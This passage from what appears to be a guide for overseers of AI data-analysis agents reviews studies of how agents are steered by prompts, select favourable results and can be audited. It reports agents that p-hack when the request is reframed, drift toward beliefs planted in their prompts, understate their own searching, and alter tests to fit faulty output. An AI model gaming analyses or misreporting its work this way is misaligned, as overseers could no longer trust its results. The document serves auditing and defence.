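Opus and Terra detected more of the real signals than the conventional test did, but they also reported a signal far more often when there was none. To separate skill from leniency, Liu loosened the conventional test until it had the same false-positive rate as each agent. After that, none of the three commercial agents was clearly better or worse than the test, and Qwen was worse. The simulation may understate what agents can do, because it contained at most one simple predictor, which the conventional test checks for directly.

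Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. Liu ran each agent three times on 20 of the samples without a signal and on 20 samples with the weak signal. Without a signal, all three verdicts from the same agent matched in 80% of samples for Opus, 85% for Sol and 70% for Terra. With the weak signal, the figures were 85%, 70% and 70%. An overseer could easily see three matching verdicts from Opus, even though it said yes to about a third of the samples that contained no signal.

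The agents were also overconfident. When Opus, Sol and Terra predicted that their models would win, they gave average probabilities of 59%, 69% and 66%, but the models won 41%, 48% and 35% of the time over the next 360 months.

### The effect of one sentence about evidence

The original instructions set no standard of evidence for answering yes. Liu then added one sentence telling the agents to answer yes only if they would reject the null hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every specification they had tried, though the agents still chose their own tests.

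| | False positives without the rule | False positives with the rule | Detections without the rule | Detections with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The figures without the rule differ slightly from the earlier ones for Sol and Terra because Liu ran those two again. The rule nearly eliminated false positives, but how much it reduced the detection of weak signals varied greatly between agents. Opus detected 45% of the weak signals, which is respectable because a conventional test with about the same false-positive rate would detect roughly 39%. Sol detected 6% and Terra 15%, well below the 25% or so that a conventional test would detect with a false-positive rate of only 1%, so these two agents became more cautious than the rule required. Even for Opus, a true false-positive rate of up to 8% remains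 plausible, so the rule doesn't guarantee a rate of 5%.

Whether the rule is worth using depends on how common real effects are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an overseer asks Opus 100 such questions, and 20 of them involve a real but weak signal. Without the rule, Opus would say yes about 42 times and be right about 15 times. With the rule, it would say yes about 11 times and be right about 9 times. A yes would then be right 79% of the time instead of 35%, but Opus would miss 11 of the 20 real signals instead of 5. An overseer who is screening ideas for further testing might prefer to go without the rule, while one who will act on the answer immediately might prefer to use it.

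A stricter significance level would not settle the complaints case, because both results are significant even at the 1% level. It would reduce the risk of mistaking a chance pattern for a real one, but it would not show whether the code treated the blanks correctly.

The overseer can also take the final decision away from the agent. In a further analysis, Liu applied a fixed statistical test to the agents' forecasts on the later months, which the agents had never seen. The test gave false positives at most 5% of the time and, for the commercial agents, detected 25% to 28% of the weak signals. It works only if the later data are independent of the data the agent used. In another set of samples, some sequences of returns appeared in both periods, so a model that had matched those sequences could pass the test without finding a real predictor.

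An overseer can measure an agent's error rates in the same way, using shuffled copies of data similar to the overseer's own. Each fresh run should get a different shuffle, so that one chance pattern can't mislead all the runs. If 59 runs produce no false positives, the false positive rate is probably below 5%, by the formula for unanimous runs given earlier. The overseer can then plant effects in the data to measure how often the agent misses them.

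The measured error rates apply only to that model, prompt and kind of data, so a rate measured with a neutral prompt doesn't apply to a run whose prompt hinted at the answer. Liu gave the commercial agents 160 samples, some with a signal and some without, under three prompts. One was neutral, an optimistic one added that earlier research pointed to a real signal, and a sceptical one added that success was very unlikely. Opus reported a signal in 32% of the samples under the sceptical prompt, 46% under the neutral one and 61% under the optimistic one. For Sol, the figures were 19%, 38% and 59%, and for Terra, 34%, 68% and 87%.

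## Checking whether the result was selected or steered

Liu's agents reported more signals under an optimistic prompt, so a person who wants a positive result can make one more likely by rewording the prompt. It is even easier to run the agent several times with the same prompt and report only the run with the preferred answer.

In the complaints example, two of model A's ten runs counted the blanks as late and found that the agency's rate had fallen. Suppose that 20% is also the model's long-run share. A critic of the agency who does ten runs then has a probability of

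1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

of getting at least one that reports a fall. On average, the first one appears on the fifth attempt. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, a run in which the agent tried 100 specifications took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so five would cost about $8.

The run the critic publishes may contain no error. Its code returns −2.5 points every time, and counting the blanks as late is a defensible choice. Rerunning the script or reviewing it line by line would not reveal the problem, which is that the critic left out other runs.

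An agent can also select a result on its own, by trying several analyses in one run and reporting the most impressive one. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from a valid test. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%.

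The prompt used the word "compelling", which an agent could reasonably take to mean significant, but it didn't ask for a false result. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen those analyses after looking at the data.

### Prompts that ask for support

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* measures how far a prompt can move the conclusion when the data, hypothesis and estimand stay the same. The researchers used three datasets:

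- the football records, with the red-card hypothesis described earlier
- a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, with the hypothesis that the assistance makes tasks take longer
- a long-running US election survey, with the hypothesis that people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to their stated ideology

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models analysed each dataset under five prompts. One was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible, and one called it plausible. The fourth asked the agent to find specifications that supported the hypothesis within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged *p-hacking* (trying analyses until one gives the desired result).

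With all four models, support for the hypothesis was lowest under the "implausible" prompt and highest under the p-hacking prompt. The gap between these two prompts ranged from 34 percentage points for the election survey to 66 for the programming trial. Most of the gap came from the two prompts that asked for support, and calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect.

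An auditor agent built on Sonnet 4.5 then read the full transcript of each run, including the commands and their output. It rejected runs that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or handled uncertainty badly. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The table gives the percentage the auditor rejected.

| Prompt | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 Coder | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
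| Hypothesis implausible | 21 | 8 | 13 | 31 | 21 |
| Neutral | 29 | 5 | 19 | 29 | 23 |
| Hypothesis plausible | 21 | 3 | 17 | 31 | 22 |
| Find support | 39 | 41 | 33 | 82 | 53 |
| P-hack | 32 | 48 | 57 | 84 | 57 |

The auditor rejected runs whose prompt encouraged p-hacking more than twice as often as runs with a neutral prompt, and its explanations for the p-hacking runs mentioned specification searches and exaggerated findings far more often. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in support between the prompts, especially in the programming trial, but didn't close it. The auditor still passed 43% of the p-hacking runs. It rejected nearly a quarter of the neutral runs, so a failed audit isn't proof of steering.

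Haiku's rejection rate barely changed between the neutral and p-hacking prompts, while Sonnet's rose from 5% to 48%. These rates don't show whether Haiku searched less or the auditor missed more of its searching.

### Prompts that only state a belief

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief, such as a pro- or anti-immigration view, and then asked it to analyse the data rigorously. The agents were not told to find support for the belief. The four questions concerned immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent, running Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, tried ten specifications in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 as its finding. Twenty agents were assigned to each of the two opposing beliefs on each question, for a total of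 160 reports.

On all four questions, the findings leaned towards the assigned belief. Agents with pro-immigration views tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while agents with anti-immigration views tended to report that it lowers support. For each percentage point added to the immigrant share, their estimates of the change in support differed by 2.0 points on average. The gap between human teams with the same opposing views was 2.8 points.

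The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.8 points, so some of the disagreement came from fitting noise in opposite directions.

The reviewing agent, built on GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), at similar rates for both sides. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field rated each of 40 reports, and at least two of the three passed 31 (78%). They agreed only weakly, so another panel might have passed noticeably more or fewer.

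Both kinds of reviewer saw a summary of the chosen specification, about as detailed as in a published article, but not the other 99 specifications. The auditor in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* read complete transcripts and caught many of the steered runs. The comparison isn't clean because the two experiments used different prompts, but it is still a good reason for an overseer to ask for the transcript.

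The saved specifications show where the bias entered. In the first round, the opposing agents got nearly identical results. The gap grew over the next nine rounds as each side tried more of the choices that favoured it, and grew again when the agents picked their final results. In one case, two opposing agents got almost the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. The adjustment is reasonable, but only the agent whose position conflicted with the first estimate chose to make it.

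Alizadeh and colleagues found a much smaller effect on the same question. They told their agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimates hardly moved. The number of runs that supported this belief rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but both increases could easily be due to chance.

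Differences in what the two experiments measured may explain part of the contrast in their results. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt and averaged every estimate in a run, which would hide any selection at the last step. The other experiment compared two opposing beliefs and looked only at the result each agent chose to report. The experiments also used different models, and nobody has tested which difference matters. An overseer who finds a belief in the prompt should therefore check its effect rather than assume it was harmless.

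### Verdicts that change without the estimates

The prompt described earlier, which told agents to select the results closest to the hypothesis, changed most of Claude Code's verdicts but barely changed its estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the research plans and conclusions to find out how this happened.

| Claude Code, 20 runs per prompt | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for support |
|---|---|---|
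| Runs that found support | 2 | 18 |
| Plans that stated a decision rule | 11 | 8 |
| Conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan | 10 | 2 |
| Support among runs with no stated rule | 2 of 9 | At least 10 of 12 |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the prompt worked mainly because agents left out the decision rule. Without one, an agent with mixed estimates can report them as support. But the number of plans without a rule rose only from 9 to 12, too small an increase to account for 16 extra verdicts of support. Including a rule was also not enough to prevent the effect. By subtraction, none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule found support, compared with at least six of the eight under the other prompt.

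The rules also became easier to satisfy. Under the neutral prompt, six plans required a minimum number of significant results, such as four of the six policy areas, but only two did under the prompt asking for support. In three runs the agent loosened its standard outright, and in one of these it counted 16 of 18 effects pointing in the expected direction as support. The largest change was in how many conclusions quoted the rule, so an auditor should check both that the agent wrote a rule and that it applied it.

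Codex's verdicts, by contrast, changed little, and the number of its plans with an explicit rule rose from none to three. However, five runs, up from one, counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two immigration measures had a significant negative effect. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate and the two are independent, such a rule has a combined rate of almost 10%.

### Do agents refuse to p-hack?

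Samuel Asher and colleagues tested this in a February 2026 working paper, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* They used data from four published political-science studies that had found little or no effect, and increased the pressure step by step for a significant result. Balani and Panda (2026) summarise the findings in *Reporting Under Pressure*. Both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests to produce significant results, which they called scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented a search through specifications as a way of reporting uncertainty, they searched systematically and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater where the study's design left more choices open.

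An agent that refuses a blunt request can therefore still comply with the same request in more respectable language. An auditor who only searches the prompts for words like "significant" would miss the version that worked. It is safer to check what the prompt asks the agent to do with the results, such as choosing the largest estimate or reporting only one end of a range.

### Measuring how unusual the result is

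If nobody admits to selecting a result, an overseer can still measure how far it lies from what other analyses would have found. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes the *m-value*, short for multiverse value, for this purpose. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and allows for different data. An m-value keeps the data fixed and is the probability that another defensible analysis would give a result at least this extreme. For a reported result t,

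m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result of t or less) and (share with a result of t or more).

The shares come from Agentic Bootstrap, the sampling method mentioned earlier. Its agents have opposing and neutral personas, and a reviewing agent removes any logged specifications with serious errors.

Suppose a consultant reports that the agency's rate rose by six points. Agents log 200 acceptable specifications, three of which show a rise of at least six points. The m-value is 2 × 3/200 = 0.03, so the consultant's result is near the edge of what the agents found. If the overseer adds 200 specifications from a second model, and 25 of those show a rise of at least six points, the m-value becomes 2 × 28/400 = 0.14, even though the consultant's analysis and the data haven't changed.

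An m-value is therefore meaningful only together with the models, prompts and personas behind it. *ForkSCOPE* points out that the agents in the original experiment varied seven kinds of choice that the researchers had set in advance, so a choice outside those seven might never appear. The number of runs also matters, because an agent builds each round on the last. If the first 200 specifications came from only two runs, they would be a much smaller sample than they seem. The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole runs when they calculated the uncertainty.

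They applied the method to 897 estimates from 42 human teams in the immigration study, using 4,392 agent specifications that cost about $100 in total. If the human estimates had been random draws from the same distribution, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual figure was 13.5%. It was 40% among the statistically significant human estimates and 16.7% among the agents' significant estimates.

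The researchers interpret this excess as consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it could also mean that people analyse data differently from agents. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that no agent had used, and a group with different habits can produce extreme results without selective reporting. Repeating the exercise with Codex gave the same classification for 93% of the estimates, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one agent but doesn't rule out the influence of habits that agents share.

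A small m-value can also occur without selection or steering, since an unusual analysis may be the only correct one. The m-value doesn't reveal selection between two common answers. For example, nine of the 20 complaints runs found a fall of 2.5 points, so if a critic picked one of those, the result would have an m-value of 0.9.

### What the overseer should ask for

The most useful evidence is a complete log of runs and prompts, including failed runs, pilot runs and earlier wordings. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* argues that researchers should disclose their exact prompts along with their code and data. If the log shows that the critic did ten runs and eight showed a rise, the overseer can report all ten. A log is weak evidence if the person under audit could edit it or chose when to start it. The logging program should start with every session, and the overseer can compare the number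 of runs it recorded with the model provider's bill.

The auditor can use the log to find the decision rule in the agent's plan, confirm that the agent saved it before any results, and apply it to the estimates independently. If this leads to a different verdict from the agent's, the overseer should use the one based on the rule. If the plan has no rule, someone who hasn't seen the estimates can write one, perhaps with a standard of evidence like Liu's 5% rule.

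The auditor should then remove anything in the prompt that suggests which answer somebody expects or wants, keep the estimand and the facts about the data, and do a batch of fresh runs. Twenty runs per prompt would easily reveal a change as large as Claude Code's, from 2 supportive verdicts to 18. With that many runs, a rise from 2 to 5 could be chance, so the auditor needs a larger batch to rule out a smaller effect.

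Fresh runs on the full data don't reveal whether the agent itself picks analyses by their p-values. Gunsilius and colleagues test for this by replaying the agent, with the same prompt, on random subsamples of the data. They also execute the code of the reported analysis on each subsample, to see where it gives a p-value at least as low as the reported one. The *selection multiplier* is

λ = (how often the agent chooses the analysis on those favourable subsamples) / (how often it chooses it overall).

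If λ is 1, the agent's choice doesn't depend on how good the result looks. If λ is greater than 1, the reported p-value is too small. When there is no effect, a valid p-value is 0.03 or lower 3% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability of such a value given that the agent chose the analysis is λ × 0.03. An agent that chooses the analysis on 60% of favourable subsamples and 30% of all subsamples has a λ of 2, so its p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06.

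In simulations, the correction reduced the false-positive rates to about 5%. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. On the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its searching, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it didn't search for a good result is therefore poor evidence that it didn't.

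The method needs many extra runs. It assumes that the agent's behavior is stable enough to measure on subsamples and that the prompt was fixed before anyone looked at the data. If a person tried six prompts and kept the one that gave the best answer, rerunning the agent with that prompt would miss the person's part in the selection.

Survival rates from a multiverse analysis can also help if nobody chooses the specifications based on their results. Gao and Xiao barred the agents that prepared the data from estimating the treatment's effect on any outcome. Another agent had to finalize the list of specifications before any agent estimated an alternative.

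### Testing the result on data the agent never saw

A result selected because it fitted chance patterns in one dataset will usually do worse in another. The overseer can therefore keep some of the data, called a *holdout*, away from the agent and test the result on it only once, at the end, because each further test makes the holdout part of the search.

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, combines a holdout with a complete log. The task was to merge 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth into one better forecast. A simple average of the forecasts is famously hard to beat. The set-up has four files:

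1. The instructions give the goal, the rules and a budget of about 200 attempts.
2. A script contains the forecasting method, and the agent may change only this file.
3. A scoring program, which the agent may not change, tests each version of the script on data up to 2016.
4. A log records the score of every version and whether the agent kept it, discarded it or saw it crash.

Claude Code ran three separate searches and tried 661 versions in total. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, so the agent could not have found them in its workspace. In the table, a score below 1 means the method's errors were smaller than those of the simple average. The p-value is from a test of whether the method beats the simple average on the later data.

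| Method | Data used in the search | Later data | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Search 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Search 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 0.85 |
| An existing method | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.13 |

All three searches seemed to beat the existing methods on the data they used, but only two did so on the later data. Search 3 did worse than the simple average. The other two lost much of their advantage, and neither improvement is statistically significant, because 36 quarters are too few for a precise comparison. The holdout is stronger evidence that Search 3 failed than that the other two found real improvements.

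The log helps explain these results. The agent's instructions were to tune one method and not combine it with others, but also to try more radical ideas if progress stalled. As improvements became harder to find, all three searches moved away from the original method. According to Shin, a correction for recent forecasting bias accounts for most of Search 2's gain on the later data, while a blend of methods that had helped Search 3 earlier made its later forecasts worse. Someone who saw only the final scripts would not know when the agent had departed from its instructions.

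Shin warns that a language model may have memorized events from the holdout period even if the data are not in its workspace. Unlike replaying the agent, the log and holdout also don't produce a corrected p-value for the original data.

For the complaints analysis, the overseer could withhold a random half of each year's records. That would expose an agent that had searched through offices and complaint types until it found one where the rate happened to rise. Estimates would be less precise, since a standard error of one point on all the records becomes about 1.4 points on half of them. The holdout would not expose a critic who chose how to treat the blanks, because the withheld half has the same share of blanks and each treatment would give much the same answer there.

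### Asking another agent to break the result

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should try to disprove a claim before anyone publishes it. It is now easy to search for unfavourable analyses as well as favourable ones, so researchers have less excuse for looking only for the favourable ones. Fa and Culjak want each claim to come with the best attempt to refute it, and suggest that journals require a runnable analysis that a reviewer's agent can challenge.

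Two agents' analyses of US health-survey data on vitamin D and depression illustrate the danger. One agent was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to make defensible choices. The first estimated that an extra 10 units of vitamin D goes with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 points lower). The second reported no evidence of a relationship (p = 0.855).

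Fa and Culjak call these conclusions conflicting, but the estimates conflict less than the stated conclusions do. Converted to the same 10 units, the second agent's interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent found a less precise analysis, not evidence against the relationship. An adversary can almost always find one by using fewer records or a noisier measure, so a loss of significance alone is a weak refutation.

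Instructions can also steer the adversary's judgment. Balani and Panda gave a language model fixed summaries of statistical results under four instructions. One summary described a real and consistent effect. Under a neutral instruction, the model misjudged this effect in none of 30 responses. When told to be brutally critical and ignore positive interpretations, it cast unjustified doubt on the effect in 29 of 30. That instruction practically dictated the answer, and another language model graded the responses, but an overseer who tells an agent to destroy a claim is giving a similar instruction.

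The overseer should therefore ask the adversary for specific tests rather than a verdict. To make a useful challenge, the adversary names an assumption, predicts what the data would look like if it were false, and runs the check. The overseer can then judge the outcome by a rule written beforehand. In the complaints case, an adversary might object that the blank records were mostly late and propose looking up a sample in the case notes. That fits Fa and Culjak's broader argument that further analysis of the same data cannot replace new measurements that distinguish between explanations.

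### When nobody logged the other runs

A saved run looks the same whether it was the first attempt or the tenth. If any other runs left no record, the auditor can only estimate how likely it is that this one was selected.

Suppose the auditor of the complaints analysis thinks there is a 10% chance that the critic did ten runs and would report a fall if any of them found one. Otherwise, the critic did a single run and reported whatever it found. Fresh runs with a neutral prompt find a fall 20% of the time. A critic who selects would report a fall with a probability of 89%, and an honest one with a probability of 20%. Given that the critic did report a fall, the probability of selection is

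(0.10 × 0.89) / (0.10 × 0.89 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 33%.

The result makes selection more likely than before, but it is still twice as likely that the critic was honest and happened to get an unusual run. Either way, the overseer can correct the impression the critic's result gives by publishing the neutral runs beside it.

Fresh runs can't show whether the published question was picked from many for its result. Someone might ask an agent about twenty different measures of the agency's performance and publish only the one that improved. If none of the measures had really changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. Every fresh run on the published question might then reproduce the result, because the chance pattern is in the data. Without a log of the other nineteen questions, the overseer's best remaining test is to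 check whether the improvement is still there in the next year's complaints.

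## Fixing the procedure for later use

The agency in the complaints example may want its on-time rate every month. If an agent writes new code each time, the published rate can change just because the code changed. Model A dropped the blanks in eight runs out of ten and counted them as late in the other two. At those odds, the code would handle blanks differently in two consecutive months 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). With a fifth of the records blank, each switch would move the rate by about five points, even if the agency's performance stayed the same.

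The overseer can prevent this by *pinning* part of the procedure, which means fixing it so that later runs use the same version.

| What the overseer pins | Differences it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A written plan: the estimand, exclusions, statistical model and decision rule | Those at every fork the plan covers | Forks nobody wrote down, departures from the plan, and bugs |
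| A gate: fixed checks that any new code must pass | Those that violate a check | Anything the checks don't cover |
| The code | All those that come from rewriting the analysis | Errors in the code, and changes in what the data mean |

An overseer who pins the code still needs a plan that defines what the code should do and a gate for deciding whether to approve it.

### The written plan

*ForkSCOPE* and multiverse analysis identify the forks that matter, and a plan fixes those choices before the next run. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* includes a small test of how well this works. The researchers gave agents the documented specification of one human team in the football study, Pope and Pope, and let them depart from it where they thought this was justified. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate. The agents had to make some choices that the documentation left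 open, but these did not change the conclusion.

The test covered only one specification, and the football results are widely known. In pilot runs for the same project, some agents recalled published findings from their training instead of analysing the data, so memory may explain part of the agreement. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents, however, often missed the published sign or significance even when given the immigration study's methods text, and several scripts in the eye-disease experiment included a variable that the plan excluded.

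The overseer can still improve a plan by giving it to a batch of fresh runs and checking what still varies. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* suggests that fixing the background variables, the rule for outliers or the method for standard errors could each narrow the results a lot. The overseer adds the missing choice to the plan and repeats the test until the remaining spread is too small to affect the decision.

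### A gate for new code

In October 2026, Mandl and colleagues proposed a way to let an agent's work vary without letting the variation spread. They call it a *deterministic envelope*. It starts from an approved state, such as a dataset and the current version of a program. The agent can then work in any way it likes, but everything it produces is provisional. At the end, a fixed check decides whether to adopt the result y:

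accept y if and only if π(y) satisfies C.

As before, π(y) stands for the properties of y that matter to whoever uses it. C is a list of conditions. Somebody has to write down both before the run.

Their example is an agent that adds a check on international bank account numbers to a payment system. Each run must meet seven conditions, including that the system rejects invalid numbers, existing tests still pass, and the agent adds no unapproved software. One run passes. The gate rejects another because it uses an unapproved library, though its code may work just as well. A third run passes with differently structured code but the same π(y), so it is equivalent to the first.

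Hamdi and colleagues' agents sometimes altered a test to fit faulty output, so the agent must not be able to change the conditions. For the same reason, one of the seven conditions is that the acceptance tests are unchanged.

Mandl and colleagues recommend placing the gate before any effect that is hard to undo, which for the agency means before publication. They also want the agent to have the option to stop and ask for a review when a requirement is ambiguous, because an agent that has to return a result may guess. An agent that stopped to ask about the blank closing dates would have been more useful to the agency than either answer.

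They have not tested the envelope and advise using agents unattended mainly where a result is much easier to check than to produce. Many data analyses don't meet this standard. For the complaints data, the overseer first has to decide how to treat the blanks, and the gate can then enforce that decision.

### Which constraints made runs agree

In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) measured the effect of such constraints on two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B. One task was to calculate expected losses on 12 loans, four of them deliberately invalid, and the other was to classify ten clauses of a contract. Dhage ran each combination of task, model and constraints 100 times.

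The basic constraints made the agent follow four steps in a fixed order, with one permitted tool per step. A program checked each step's output and allowed a limited number of retries. A stricter version also made the agent submit its plan as a list of steps and tools, and rejected any plan that didn't match the fixed order. The table gives the share of runs whose full record exactly matched the most common record.

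| Task and model | No constraints | Basic constraints | Basic constraints and a checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The basic constraints improved agreement significantly in one case and reduced it significantly in two. Dhage traced this to the wording of the agents' plans. In successful runs, the tools, steps and final outputs matched almost perfectly with or without constraints. But one plan might contain "load_document" and another "Load Document", which counted as a mismatch.

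The checked plan removed this difference partly because, once a plan passed, the system logged the standard list of steps instead of the agent's own words. Much of the jump to 100% therefore comes from no longer counting a harmless difference, which is the purpose of Mandl and colleagues' π. There was little other inconsistency to remove, so the jump doesn't show that the checked plan made the analysis itself much more consistent.

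With the checked plan, Qwen finished 14% to 25% faster than with no constraints, but Gemma took 41% to 47% longer, perhaps because it needed more attempts to produce a valid plan. Each task had only one correct path and one correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show what these constraints would do when several analyses are defensible.

### Code that runs without a model

When a script has passed the gate, the overseer can save it and run it every month with no model involved. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, built a system that does this for office work. A user specifies the workflow, and a language model writes short functions that fit into tested templates. The program then goes through four stages of validation:

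1. Security tools scan it for dangerous code, such as commands that an attacker could exploit.
2. Other tools check its syntax and data types.
3. It runs on test inputs in an isolated environment.
4. The system compares its outputs with known correct answers.

If the program fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. If the program passes, ordinary software runs it from then on, and the saved code determines every branch, retry and tool call.

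The system completed 384 of 400 tasks (96%) that involved choosing a function and extracting its inputs from a written request. The other 16 failed before deployment. Generating the code took 9,600 tokens, while asking a model directly took 552 tokens per request, so the saved code breaks even after about 17 requests (9,600 / 552). Over 1,000 requests, asking the model directly takes about 57 times as many tokens. The saved code gave the same output every time, compared with 95% of the time for the model at temperature zero.

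Some steps still need a model. On 5,680 invoices, fixed text-matching rules extracted only 20.3% of the key fields correctly, compared with 80.0% for a model that read each invoice. Trooskens and colleagues also tested saved code that calls a model to extract the fields, which also extracted 80.0% correctly. That version fixes the order of the steps, but the model's reading of an invoice can still vary.

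Both lead authors work at XY.AI Labs, a company with a commercial interest in the approach. The tasks also suited the approach, because its last stage of validation needs known correct answers. Nobody has those for the complaints data. The agency could use invented records with a known rate, but it would have to decide how to treat the blanks before it knew the right output.

A monthly analysis also has a different break-even point. At the prices reported earlier, a fresh analysis costs about $3 and a multiverse assessment about $56. If the agency paid for one assessment before pinning its code, it would need about a year and a half of monthly reports to recover the cost in model fees, not counting anyone's time. A better reason to pin the code is to make the monthly results comparable.

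*From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that gives the model a smaller role. The model turns a researcher's request into a structured statement of intent, and fixed code builds the workflow from that statement. Identical intents always produce identical workflows, so the only remaining variation is in how the model interprets the request.

### Saving programs and building them from past runs

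Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, save generated programs for another reason: to keep private data away from the model. The model receives only a description of the data, such as column names, types and ranges, and writes a program that runs on the user's own machine and can run again on later files.

In one example, a user asks which five species caused the most damage in 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife. The model receives a 4-kilobyte description of the table instead of the 1.2-megabyte table itself. The program it writes lists the two columns it needs, so the software can check that next year's table has both before running the program again.

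The saved program counts an empty cost cell as zero, so if an empty cell means that nobody recorded the cost, the program will understate the damage every year. Pawlak and colleagues say a user can check how the program treats empty cells by reading the code, but a user who can't read code would depend on the model's explanation. Huang and colleagues' finance experiment suggested that a model that never sees the data is also less likely to notice odd values.

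*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) builds workflows from records of past agent runs. Such records contain retries and dead ends, and two steps may be next to each other by coincidence. The system therefore makes a step depend on an earlier one only if it uses a value that only the earlier step could have supplied. If the evidence is ambiguous, the system marks the link as suspected and doesn't enforce the order.

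In three past sessions, agents made 34 calls to software tools to request money through a payment app. The workflow built from those sessions needed 11. El Yadouni and Li ran it on each session's task using only the routes seen in the other two sessions, and it passed 15 of 21 tests, including all 14 on two of the tasks. On the third task, it stopped without requesting any money because neither of the other sessions included a way to find that recipient. These results depended partly on hand-written code for interpreting the requests. For another task, the system stopped without producing a workflow because the records did not show whether to add songs to a playlist or remove them.

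El Yadouni and Li's system centers on a set of instructions for a language model, which they describe as frozen after five rounds of auditing. But the version they used had no version number or audit log, so they call the freeze "our testimony, not a checkable property of that release". They also acknowledge that they did not record which model followed the instructions and that they can't reproduce one of their tables from the files they released. An overseer who fixes a script for later use should therefore give it a version number, save its hash and keep both in the execution record, so that anyone can confirm that this month's script is the approved one.

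El Yadouni and Li also point out that past records show only the route an agent took, so they don't reveal which other routes would have worked. A data analysis workflow built from such records could turn an agent's habit into a rule. All 150 Claude agents in the market experiment estimated trends by fitting a line, so a workflow built from their records would always fit a line.

### The case against pinning

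A bug in pinned code repeats the same error every month. If the agent rewrote the code each month, the results might disagree and prompt someone to investigate. Pinning also gives readers a steady series, with no sign that another defensible method would produce different results.

The data can also change in ways the code doesn't detect. Pawlak and colleagues note that their saved program would stop if somebody renamed a column it needed. If a new file listed costs in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the program would run normally and return the wrong total. An agent that examined the file might notice the change.

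Pinning is still the better choice for a figure that people compare over time, provided the overseer takes some precautions. The most important is to validate the code before pinning it, using an independent reimplementation, shuffled data and planted effects. The effort these checks take matters less when the same script will run for years.

The overseer can keep the alternatives visible by saving the multiverse results with the code. The agency could even pin the whole multiverse. The method in *When AI Analysts Disagree* ends with one script that runs 100 or more specifications, and the agency could run that script every month without a model. Readers would then see whether the main figure and its alternatives move in the same direction.

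To detect changes in the data, Pawlak and colleagues suggest comparing each new file's types, ranges and categories with the original file's, and warning the user if they differ. They have not tested this, and they acknowledge that it would miss some changes, such as when a status code's meaning changes but its possible values stay the same. The overseer therefore also needs conditions for reopening the procedure that don't depend on an automatic warning, such as a new computer system, a change in office practice or a fixed review date.

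### Rules that require deterministic models

Regulators may require repeatable output in medicines manufacturing. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, a network of medicines inspectorates, have consulted on Annex 22, a proposed addition to the rules on good manufacturing practice. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described it as a draft on 17 November 2026.

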